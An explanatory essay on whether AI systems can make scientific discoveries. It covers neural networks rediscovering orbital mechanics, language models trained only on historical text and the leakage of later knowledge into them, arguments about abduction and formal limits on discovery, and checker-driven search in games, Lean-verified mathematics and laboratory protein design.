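In *Discovering Physical Concepts with Neural Networks*, Iten, Metger and colleagues (2020) gave a neural network the directions of the sun and Mars as seen from the earth and trained it to predict those directions in later weeks. The data were simulated weekly observations covering Copernicus's lifetime. The network had to compress the first observation into two numbers, and it could move forward a week only by adding a fixed amount to each. After training, the two numbers were combinations of the angles of the earth and Mars around the sun.

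Call those angles φE and φM, and suppose that the orbits are circles with radii of 1 and 1.52. Seen from the earth, Mars is at:

(1.52 cos φM − cos φE, 1.52 sin φM − sin φE)

Mars's apparent motion is complicated and sometimes reverses, but φE, Earth's angle around the Sun, grows by about 6.9 degrees a week and φM, Mars's angle, by about 3.7. The researchers supplied the expectation that a good description consists of two quantities that change at constant rates, but they did not supply these angles.

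The same two angles also work for an astronomer who thinks the earth stands still. In the simplest version of Ptolemy's system, Mars moves around a small circle whose centre moves around the earth on a larger circle. The terms with φM give the position of that centre, the terms with φE give the position on the small circle, and both circles turn at a constant rate. The network found a very good pair of variables, but people added the interpretation that the sun is at the centre.

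Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Rediscovering Orbital Mechanics with Machine Learning*, were after the law of gravity itself. They used 30 years of positions of the sun, the planets and the large moons. Their network calculated a force for each pair of bodies, added up the forces on each body and divided by its mass to predict its acceleration. This builds in Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration. The researchers also built in Newton's third law, that two bodies pull on each other equally and in opposite directions, and the assumption that the laws are the same in every place and direction. They left the masses and the effect of distance for the network to learn. A second program, which searches for short formulas that fit, then turned the learned force into an equation equivalent to Newton's:

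F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Assuming Newton's second law makes the inverse-square law much easier to find. A planet on a circular orbit of radius r and period T has an acceleration of 4π²r/T². Jupiter is 5.20 times as far from the sun as the earth is and takes 11.86 times as long to go round, so its acceleration is 5.20/11.86², or about 1/27, of the earth's. Since 5.20² is also about 27, anyone who already takes acceleration as the sign of a force can find the inverse-square law by comparing the two planets. These assumptions still left the answer open, because the same method could have found an inverse-cube law if the planets had moved under one.

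Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, supplied much less. They trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next positions of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits accurately, even in systems that were not in its training data. They then trained it further on a small dataset to predict the force on the planet at each point. A model that already organised orbits by force should have needed few examples, but this one predicted the forces poorly. When the researchers fitted formulas to its predictions, they got a different law of gravity for each part of the data, and none resembled Newton's.

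The researchers call their general method an inductive bias probe. It starts from a theory of which facts about an input matter. Together these facts are the input's state. In Newtonian mechanics the state consists of relative positions, relative velocities and masses. The researchers create many small datasets in which the answers depend only on the state, train the model on each, and compare its predictions for new inputs. A model that has absorbed the theory should give matching answers for inputs in the same state and often different answers for inputs in different states. The researchers also applied the probe to models trained on the board game Othello, where the state is the arrangement of the pieces. These models tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. The models had been trained to predict legal moves, which required no finer distinction.

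The orbit model did not need forces either. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another because it is tiny, so each simulated planet followed an ellipse around its sun. A model that recognises the ellipse and continues it, as Kepler did, makes the same predictions as one that calculates forces. The data therefore underdetermined the theory. No number of extra orbits of this kind could have favoured Newton over Kepler, so the choice depended on the model's inductive bias.

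Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, changed that bias. They first found that the earlier model represented space poorly. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins across 100 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the earth to the sun) and given each bin its own random starting vector, so before training, neighbouring bins were no more alike than distant ones. When Liu and colleagues tried to recover a planet's true coordinates from the trained vectors, they could account for only about 86 per cent of the variation, and points on a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds. With positions represented this inaccurately, a model can hardly compute distances, let alone a force that depends on their square.

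In smaller tests on simple oscillations, the unexplained share of the variation followed the formula:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Here V is the number of bins and D is the amount of training data. Doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. The researchers' other remedy was to replace the bins with continuous coordinates. Small errors then build up as the model repeatedly predicts from its own output, so the researchers added random noise to the training positions, which made the model more robust.

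With these two changes the transformer learned to fit ellipses. To get forces, the researchers also had to stop it from looking far back. Over a short interval Δt, a planet's next position depends only on its last two positions and its acceleration a:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(Δt)²

A model that receives a long stretch of the orbit can fit the whole curve. Liu and colleagues found that a model given only the most recent positions developed internal representations of Newtonian force. They supplied far less physics than Lemos's team, since a limit on how far back the model looks doesn't specify force or mass. But they chose that limit because they knew that Newton's equations need only recent positions. An astronomer who had the same data but didn't know Newton's equations would have had two models that predicted well, and no obvious reason to prefer the one limited to recent positions.

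### Language models that stop in the past

A historical language model allows a more ambitious test, because researchers do not have to choose variables or equations for it. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on a feature in *Nature*, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed such a test at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Developers would train a language model on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could discover general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis regards this as a test for general intelligence in machines. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) also proposes testing whether AI systems can independently rediscover known breakthroughs.

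The choice of cutoff year determines what a model would have left to discover. In Zahavy's account (*LLMs can't jump*, 2026), Einstein had his central idea in 1907, while writing a review article on relativity. This idea, now called the equivalence principle, is that a person in a closed box cannot tell gravity from acceleration. From 1912 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann looked for equations to express it. By 1913 they had almost found them, but they mistakenly concluded that their candidate did not reduce to Newton's law for weak gravity, and lost two years. Einstein published the principle in the 1907 review, so a model with a 1911 cutoff could read it there. The model would still have to find the mathematics, which would be a great but different achievement. If its corpus were only in English, it would probably miss the review, which was in German.

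Nobody has run Hassabis's test at close to the scale of a modern model, but several people have built smaller versions. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained GPT-1900, which has 3.29 billion parameters, on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, mostly books and American newspapers. Hla's *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes how one version was then trained on old physics texts, next on examples of physics questions and answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, which rewards better answers. The prompts described observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect, the spectrum of light from hot objects and radioactive decay, and the model had to work out why that physics failed. This version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation, and a later one did better.

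The best-known answer concerns the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. As 张 reports, the model once suggested that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses. That is close to Einstein's proposal of 1905 that light of frequency f comes in packets of energy hf, where h is a constant. If an electron needs energy W to escape, it leaves with at most:

K = hf − W

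For potassium, W is about 2.3 electronvolts. A packet of violet light carries about 3.1, so electrons can leave with up to 0.8. A packet of deep red light carries about 1.8, which is too little to free an electron, however bright the light is. The phrase "independent pulses" doesn't explain these results unless the energy of a pulse is connected to the colour of the light. The idea that light comes in separate pieces was also not new in 1900, since Newton had thought of light as particles. In most cases the model failed, producing text that sounded like old physics but didn't connect the observations.

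Hla's prompts also revealed more than they seem to. They told the model which observations mattered, whereas astronomers who knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit spent decades looking for another planet to explain it. For general relativity, Hla supplied Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, which contains most of the equivalence principle. The published model also comes from the training step at which its score peaked. This is ordinary engineering practice, but it means that someone who knew the modern answers helped choose which version to keep.

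*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie-1930, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including patents, scientific journals and court decisions. The researchers want to see whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935. So far they have published a smaller test of novelty, in which their historical models wrote programs in Python, a language that dates from 1991. They put a few example programs in the prompt and gave each model 100 attempts at every problem. All the correct solutions were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one, the model was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. The result is modest,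 but the model could not have copied it from text written before 1931, and Levine and colleagues think it suggests some grasp of inverse functions.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters. Its corpus contains 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, nearly 98 per cent of them from books in Harvard's library. The cutoff would suit a test on general relativity, but Luo and colleagues concentrated on the more basic problem of keeping later information out of the model.

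### How later knowledge gets in

Leakage, the presence of later knowledge in a historical model, can spoil any of these tests. Libraries sometimes record the wrong date for a book, and later editors add introductions and footnotes to old texts. The scanned books in TypewriterLM's corpus carried ownership stamps, catalogue numbers and notes about donors, which the researchers removed along with web addresses. Another historical model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". Long-running newspapers are also a risk. Hla's corpus includes a Montana paper published from 1886 to 1946, so excluding its later issues depends on each issue being dated correctly.

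Older text-recognition software makes so many mistakes on scanned pages that, in tests by Levine and colleagues, models trained on its output learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 per cent. Newer AI systems read old pages more accurately, but they sometimes insert modern facts.

Later knowledge can also enter when developers teach a model to hold a conversation, because they usually use modern examples or modern graders. Levine and colleagues took their first examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used a current model, Claude, to grade talkie's answers. After this training, an earlier version of talkie wrote in the numbered lists typical of today's chatbots. Luo and colleagues accepted an answer as a training example only if all its words, apart from a short list of common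 ones such as "the", came from a particular passage written before 1913. They still used Claude to write the first 1,000 questions, which people then checked.

Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) warn in *Time Machine Experiments* that telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1911, for example, doesn't reliably remove what it knows about later years. That knowledge may still influence an answer that mentions no later event. They also insist that researchers test the system people use, since keeping later knowledge out of the first stage of training doesn't guarantee that the finished system is free of it.

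Researchers measure leakage in two main ways. One is to see how surprising a model finds descriptions of events from different years. If the model gives a description of n bytes the probability p, then its surprise in bits per byte is:

−log₂(p) / n

For a description of 50 bytes, a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰ gives a surprise of 1.0, and a probability of 1 in 2⁶⁰ gives 1.2. This small difference in score means that the second text is about 1,000 times less likely under the model. Levine and colleagues tested talkie on nearly 5,000 events and found that surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s. Luo and colleagues used 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and found that surprise rose for historical models on events after their cutoffs, but stayed comparatively flat for Llama 3.1, a modern model.

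An average like this can miss a leak, because a few stray documents barely change it. Luo and colleagues therefore asked models to explain particular events and give the year, keeping 1,744 questions that a modern model could answer. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests a leak, though a model could sometimes calculate the answer, as with an eclipse. Direct questions have revealed leaks in talkie. When asked who was president in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt and listed his legislation. Its answers also included the division of Germany after the Second World War.

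Neither measure is a good test for later physics in the corpus. A corpus could be free of later politics and still contain one misdated textbook that explains light quanta. Hla's descriptions of the data also disagree. *Pre-1900 Corpus* states that every document dates from before 1900, but *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* notes that the standard base model includes some later data, and describes a cleaner alternative. This possible contamination makes the remark about pulses of light hard to interpret. It doesn't explain the failures, since extra knowledge should have made the task easier.

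### Whether language models can invent an explanation

Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that no current kind of language model could have done what Einstein did. The argument uses the philosopher Charles Peirce's distinction between three forms of inference. Deduction applies a rule to a case, as when an astronomer calculates an orbit from the law of gravity. Induction infers a rule from many cases. Abduction invents an explanation for a surprising result, as Le Verrier did when he attributed Uranus's unexpected path to an unseen planet.

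According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might*, Zahavy accepts that language models can choose the best explanation from known candidates, as a doctor does when diagnosing a disease. Le Verrier's planet would be an example, since astronomers already knew what planets do. But Zahavy thinks language models lack "manipulative abduction", which produces a kind of explanation nobody has yet put into words. Einstein imagined being in an accelerating lift, where released objects seem to fall together, and concluded that this was not just an imitation of gravity. Zahavy thinks Einstein drew on the bodily experience of weight and falling, which a system trained on text doesn't have.

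The argument also has to rule out induction. Zahavy points out that Newton's theory had almost no errors to correct. Mercury orbits the sun about 415 times a century, or about 538 million arcseconds, and the unexplained shift in its orbit over that time was 43 arcseconds. A discrepancy of one part in 12.5 million would have had little effect on a program that minimised its average error in predicting planets, though that depends on how the program scores errors. Astronomers compared the shift with the precision of their instruments, and by that standard it was large and persistent.

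A language model does not have to start from planetary data. Einstein was motivated by a conflict between theories. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at a distance, while in electromagnetism, effects spread through a field at the speed of light. Zahavy grants that an AI system could find such a conflict in the literature, and that it could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's starting assumptions. The remaining dispute is whether it could produce the equivalence principle.

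The principle might not require bodily experience. If gravity pulls on an object with a force proportional to its gravitational mass m₁, and the object resists acceleration in proportion to its inertial mass m₂, then:

m₂a = m₁g, so a = g whenever m₁ = m₂

Experiments had shown that inertial and gravitational mass are equal to within about one part in a billion, which means that objects fall with the same acceleration whatever their mass. In an accelerating lift without gravity, released objects also approach the floor with an acceleration that doesn't depend on their mass. Anyone comparing the two results on paper could notice that they match. Recognising that the match was important, and extending it from falling objects to light and clocks, took more insight, but Zahavy's paper doesn't prove that this insight must come from sensation. Einstein said that words played little role in his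 thinking, but that is evidence only about how he reached the idea himself.

As a remedy, Zahavy proposes giving AI systems simulated worlds in which they can experiment, for example by cutting the cable of a lift. These experiments could help a system notice that objects fall together. But if the simulator follows Newton's laws, no experiment inside it will show gravity bending light. The system would still have to treat the equivalence of gravity and acceleration as more fundamental than it is in the simulator.

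Recent results in mathematics also count somewhat against the view that AI systems are generally unable to form new concepts. 张 quotes Sendhil Mullainathan, an economist and computer scientist who worked on the orbit study, as calling an AI system's disproof of an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős a genuine conceptual advance because it introduced small new abstractions. Mullainathan adds that the disproof combined ideas already in the literature and was not a leap like Einstein's. Zahavy's proposal about physical simulation covers only the physical sciences, so the disproof doesn't directly contradict it.

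### Formal limits on discovery

Two papers from 2026 start from the suspicion that models can't go beyond their data and try to derive a precise limit. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) is the more careful of the two. It builds on a theorem by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala about why language models make false statements. In their setting, each training document contains one true statement. A statement that occurs exactly once is a monofact, and the monofact rate μ is the number of monofacts divided by the number of documents N. If 2,000 of 10,000 documents contain a statement found nowhere else, μ is 0.2. By a classic result in statistics, the chance that the next document contains a statement not seen before is also about 0.2. Similarly, someone who keeps seeing new species on a walk should expect to see more.

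Kalai and Vempala assumed that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and that false statements vastly outnumber true ones. On those assumptions a model that says something new will almost certainly be wrong, and discovery is practically impossible for any algorithm. This resembles the uniform average in Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem, and has the same weakness. Uzunoglu and colleagues drop the assumption for a "frontier" of promising candidates, each of which has a probability between α and β of being true, given the training data. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected share of a model's output that consists of true discoveries is at most:

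β × (μ + c + √(3 ln(3/δ) / N))

Here c is the calibration error, which measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies of statements in the source of the training data. With μ = 0.2, c = 0.05, N = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and β = 0.5, the limit is about 0.14. The researchers also prove a lower limit, which depends on α and on how much of the model's new output falls outside the frontier. If α is 0.1 and half of the new output falls outside, the same values give a lower limit of only about 0.005, provided that false statements outnumber true ones by enough.

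The theorem sets an upper limit on the share of a model's outputs that are discoveries, but it doesn't show that models can't discover things. If one output in 1,000 is a discovery, 10,000 independent outputs will almost certainly include at least one, and people who can check them will find it. The limit also rises with the calibration error, which could be large for a model that searched for good ideas instead of reproducing the frequencies in its training text. The limit would then allow almost any share of discoveries.

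The definitions restrict the theorem further. Uzunoglu and colleagues count a statement as true only if the source of the training documents could have produced it. This works for the next chemical compound in a catalogue, but it would make general relativity false in 1911 unless physicists of the time had some chance of writing the theory down. The frontier also excludes statements that follow with near certainty from the training data, so a proof of an old conjecture from familiar axioms might not count as a discovery.

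Within those bounds, the experiments support the theory. The researchers trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences with given effects. They counted an answer as a discovery only if it exactly matched a target in test data from after the model's knowledge cutoff. Training sets with more monofacts consistently led to more discoveries in both fields and in two families of models, and differences in the variety of the data didn't explain the effect. But if each frontier candidate has at most a 10 per cent chance of being true, the model should produce at least nine false candidates for every true one.

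*The Novelty Horizon, H_N* (Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua, 2026) makes a much stronger claim, that language models cannot produce valid scientific data beyond a "novelty horizon". A task lies beyond this horizon if it requires extrapolation outside the convex hull of the training data, causal reasoning that the training data did not encode, or information from after the training cutoff. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the training examples. If the examples are numbers, the smallest 0 and the largest 10, the hull is the interval from 0 to 10.

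The first condition is too easy to meet. With yes-or-no inputs, no case is a weighted average of other cases, so every unseen case lies outside the hull. In the committee example, the two missing voting patterns lie outside it, but a program that assumes majority voting can still predict their outcomes correctly. The same holds for sentences if one represents each word by a separate yes-or-no input. The second condition risks making the claim true by definition, since one can explain any failure by saying that the training data did not encode the reasoning the task required.

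The paper's evidence comes from one electrical circuit, a short circuit in which diodes limit the voltage. Kimuya and colleagues had a language model write programs to generate measurements, with and without a full description of the procedure, and compared the generated measurements with real ones. The generated voltage, current and resistance satisfied Ohm's law almost perfectly, with a typical error of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, compared with about 6 × 10⁻³ ohms for the real measurements. Real instruments measure voltage and current separately, so their errors don't cancel. When the model had the full procedure, it also put every reading below 0.3 volts, where the diodes have little effect.

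These methods are useful for catching invented data, and they show that the model simulated the circuit badly, but they do not establish a limit on discovery. A physicist who had never connected the circuit would also have had to take the measurements before supplying them. Kimuya and colleagues conclude from the model's failure despite detailed instructions that the limit is structural, but one model's failure on one circuit would also be expected if a better model could succeed.

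### Whether the models were simply too weak

The simplest explanation for the failures of historical language models is that they are tiny by current standards and learned from scarce, badly scanned text. Luo and colleagues tested several of them on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. Most questions have four options, so random guessing would get about 25 per cent right.

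| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

These scores are for the base models, before any training in conversation or reasoning, and some questions assume knowledge that nobody had in 1900. Even so, GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on the harder questions, so its failure to invent quantum theory seems a poor basis for conclusions about the limits of language models.

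Size is only part of the reason. Qwen3-4B is hardly larger than GPT-1900, but its developers trained it on about 36 trillion tokens, more than 1,600 times as many. GPT-2 XL did better than TypewriterLM with less than a quarter of the parameters, which suggests that the kind and quality of the text also matter. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model similar in ability to the original ChatGPT of 2022. A 1911 cutoff would leave less text, so Hassabis's test may never be possible with a model that learned as much from old text as today's models have learned from the web.

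A fairer test would include a control. Levine and colleagues have trained a "modern twin" of talkie with the same design and amount of computation, but on recent web pages. If the twin can't explain the photoelectric effect clearly after reading about it, a model of the same design can't be expected to invent the explanation. If the twin can explain it but a model with an earlier cutoff can't work out the explanation from the observations, the failure is more informative, though differences in text quality would still complicate the comparison. On ordinary benchmarks, talkie does worse than its twin, but about half the gap disappears when the researchers leave out questions that would have made no sense in 1930.

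The reply is weaker for the orbit experiments. Vafa and colleagues' model was also small by today's standards, about the size of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), but it trained on 20 billion tokens of clean simulated data and did its assigned task very well. Liu and colleagues studied what would improve such a model's map of space. More data brought diminishing returns and longer vectors helped little or not at all, but reducing the number of bins from 7,000 to 128 improved the map greatly.

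## Discoveries settled by proof, play or experiment

A model that can make many attempts and find out which ones work has an advantage over one that has to get an idea right unaided. Such a system generates candidates, such as moves, proofs or molecules, and a checker, a procedure outside the model, accepts or rejects each one. The accepted candidates then guide further search, or developers use them as new training data. The checker's verdicts add information that the original data didn't contain, which is how the system can go beyond what it learned from that data.

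The generator can be wrong nearly all the time. The limit that Uzunoglu and colleagues derived for the share of discoveries in a model's output matters less here, because the checker discards the rest. The checker's own errors matter a great deal, though. If a fraction p of the candidates are good, and the checker accepts all of these but also a fraction f of the bad ones, the share of accepted candidates that are good is:

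p / (p + f(1 − p))

With p = 0.001 and f = 0.01, only 9 per cent of the accepted candidates are good, and a system trained on them would learn mostly from mistakes. With f = 0.0001, 91 per cent of the accepted candidates are good.

### Games

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by playing against itself. Its designers gave it the rules but no human games. For each position, a neural network estimates how promising each legal move a is, p(a), and what the result will be, v, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. A search then looks ahead along the promising lines and produces better move probabilities, π(a). AlphaZero chooses moves this way until the game ends, and the rules determine the actual result, z. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, training reduces:

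(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

The formula doesn't include anyone's opinion about good play. Its first term shrinks as the network gets better at predicting results, and its second shrinks as the network's first guesses get closer to what the search finds. A better network improves the next search, which in turn improves the network.

The search has to be selective. Chess has about 10⁴⁷ positions, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second. At that speed it would need about 4 × 10³⁴ years to examine them all. Its opponent Stockfish, then a leading conventional program that used evaluation rules written by people, examined 70 million a second. AlphaZero still won 28 games of their first match, drew 72 and lost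 none. Critics thought the settings were unfair to Stockfish, but in a later match of 1,000 games AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. *Learning to Play* emphasises that the same design worked for chess, shogi and Go, whereas earlier strong chess and shogi programs were each built for a single game.

People don't necessarily learn anything from a program that beats them. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) investigated whether AlphaZero had chess concepts that people lacked but could learn. They compared the lines of play it preferred with inferior lines it had considered, and looked for patterns of network activity that distinguished the two. They kept a pattern only if it was more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones and another copy of the program could learn it from examples. Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that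 illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new positions. All four did better on the new positions than they had on the first ones.

With only four players, luck is hard to rule out. If each had an even chance of doing better the second time, all four would improve in about one in 16 such studies. Practice with unusual positions may also have helped. The study gives some evidence that grandmasters can learn from AlphaZero, but any judgment of how new the concepts are depends on how well a collection of games represents what people know about chess.

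### Theorems

A proof can be checked much more strictly than a laboratory result. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that mathematicians leave it to a computer. Many use Lean, a programming language for writing such proofs.

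On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann had proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, ζ, which encodes the prime numbers:

if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2

*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that a proof of the hypothesis gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. The proof ran to 17 million lines, and the Lean community certified it the next day. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that a second, independently written program checked the 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend and found no errors. Understanding the proof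 took longer, and Rubinstein's explanation for human readers, which had reached 265 pages by 22 November, still took thirteen intermediate claims as given.

Two weeks later an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. According to the conjecture, any smooth space that matches the four-dimensional sphere S⁴ continuously also matches it smoothly, without creases or corners. One exception is enough to refute this. To show that a space X is an exception, mathematicians use an invariant, a quantity or structure I that is the same for any two spaces that match smoothly:

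if I(X) ≠ I(S⁴), then X does not match S⁴ smoothly

OpenAI published two proofs, which use different invariants. One relies on "lasagna modules", which Morrison had earlier defined with two colleagues (*The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, 2026). The other uses monopoles, a tool from physics, and has a Lean proof. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that Lean checked a single exceptional space, while the accompanying papers conclude that there are infinitely many.

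*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the LessWrong author djbinder, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, which is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade, so AI systems were not just good at finding exceptions.

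The success rate per problem is much lower. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and its October release covered 372 of them, or 9 per cent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved. *FrontierMath Erdos* gave five models the same open problems and a budget of $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra solved 3 per cent and the others solved none. The test's designers warn that companies announce successes and keep quiet about failures. But a low rate doesn't invalidate the results themselves, since one correct proof settles a problem however many attempts failed.

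### Multiplying faster than experts thought possible

Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis, so a model that followed its training text would have predicted the right answer. Integer multiplication is a better test of whether a system can depart from its training text.

The school method multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, which takes about n² steps for two n-digit numbers. Murtagh (2026), in *Mathematicians still don’t know the fastest way to multiply numbers*, recounts that mathematicians thought for millennia that this was the fastest method, until a 23-year-old, Anatoly Karatsuba, found a faster one in 1960. Karatsuba's method splits each number into halves, aB + b and cB + d, where B is a power of ten. Their product is:

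acB² + (ad + bc)B + bd

Two numbers can be multiplied by splitting the digits of each into halves, a and b for the first number and c and d for the second. This takes three smaller multiplications instead of four, because ac and bd are needed anyway and ad + bc equals (a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd. Repeating the split for numbers of 1,024 digits replaces about a million one-digit multiplications with roughly 59,000.

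Later methods were faster still. In 2021 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven published an algorithm that takes on the order of n log n steps, which experts widely believed to be the best possible. In October 2026 OpenAI's model found one that takes on the order of:

n (log n)^(1 − ε)

In the first version ε was 2⁻¹⁸². The saving would reach a factor of two only when log₂ n reached 2 to the power of 2¹⁸², so no computer will ever benefit from this version. It is still a large theoretical advance. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, calls the gap exponentially larger than those closed by several earlier records. Harvey also notes that this result, unlike most of OpenAI's others, had not been expected to be true.

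A model trained to continue text about multiplication would learn to write that n log n is probably optimal. That opinion could have discouraged the search for a faster algorithm, but it was not a premise of the mathematics, so it couldn't make a correct algorithm fail. By the test applied earlier to Millikan's oil drops, the opinion left the answer open. The training text also contained what was needed to refute it, since the new algorithm builds directly on the one from 2021. It is harder to know who decided to look for the new algorithm. Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI had published its prompts for only ten of the October results, so in most cases outsiders can't tell how much people guided the model towards the answer.

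As of 20 October, Harvey knew of no Lean proof of the multiplication result, and worked through parts of the argument for two weeks with Claude's help. A related result has passed the stricter check of a Lean proof. The fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies, also takes about n log n operations, and mathematicians had long wondered whether it could take fewer. In November OpenAI proved that the minimum in the standard theoretical model is about n√(log n). *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) reports that an outsider rebuilt and rechecked OpenAI's Lean proof.

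As with multiplication, experts had guessed wrong about a question on quantum computers, which Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007. OpenAI's model proved the opposite of what most researchers expected (Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*).

### Laboratory tests

Nobody can deduce from axioms whether a new protein will attach to a virus. In 2025 Kyle Swanson, James Zou and colleagues described in *Nature* a system called the Virtual Lab, in which several copies of a language model take roles such as immunologist and critic and discuss a goal set by a human researcher. The goal here was to find nanobodies (small antibody fragments) that attach to recent variants of the virus that causes Covid-19. The system proposed modifying four known nanobodies, and chose a protein language model to suggest mutations and two other programs to predict how well each mutant would attach to the virus's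 spike protein. The best mutants from each round became the starting point for the next.

People then made and tested 92 of the designs. More than 90 per cent were soluble proteins that cells could produce, as any usable nanobody must be. Two, or about 2 per cent, did what the researchers most wanted and attached better than before to a recent variant while still attaching strongly to the original strain.

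The search checked designs against the programs' predictions, and the laboratory tested only the final ones. This feedback loop is weaker than AlphaZero's, in which every game ended with a result under the real rules. Laboratory tests are slow and expensive, so researchers have to ration them. If the predictions are wrong in a consistent way, many rounds of search can produce designs that do better in the prediction software than against the virus.

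### What the checkers take for granted

Each checker applies a criterion that people have already made precise. In chess, people supply the rules and the value of each result. AlphaZero scores a loss as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as 1. Suppose it can choose between a certain draw and a risky line with a 45 per cent chance of winning and a 55 per cent chance of losing. The risky line is worth 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.1, so the draw is better. But in a tournament that awards three points for a win and one for a draw, the risky line is worth 1.35 points and the draw only 1. No amount of self-play on the first scale would reveal that the players cared about tournament points.

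Lean does not check its axioms or whether the formal statement of a theorem is the intended one. Rubinstein found that the Riemann proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, one of which is a version of the axiom of choice, a principle that most mathematicians accept. The statement needs more care, because if someone accidentally wrote a theorem about every whole number that is both even and odd, Lean would accept a proof of any conclusion, since no such number exists. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had published a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in the shared library Mathlib more than a year before the proof. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that experts had vetted this statement, and that two independent tools confirmed that it matched the theorem Alpöge proved.

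Other Lean proofs have had less scrutiny. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such proofs, warns readers to test AI-written Lean code before relying on it. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a passage from the post reporting that about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not said that the code proved every main theorem, so the mistake would be the reader's if they saw the word "Lean" and assumed it did.

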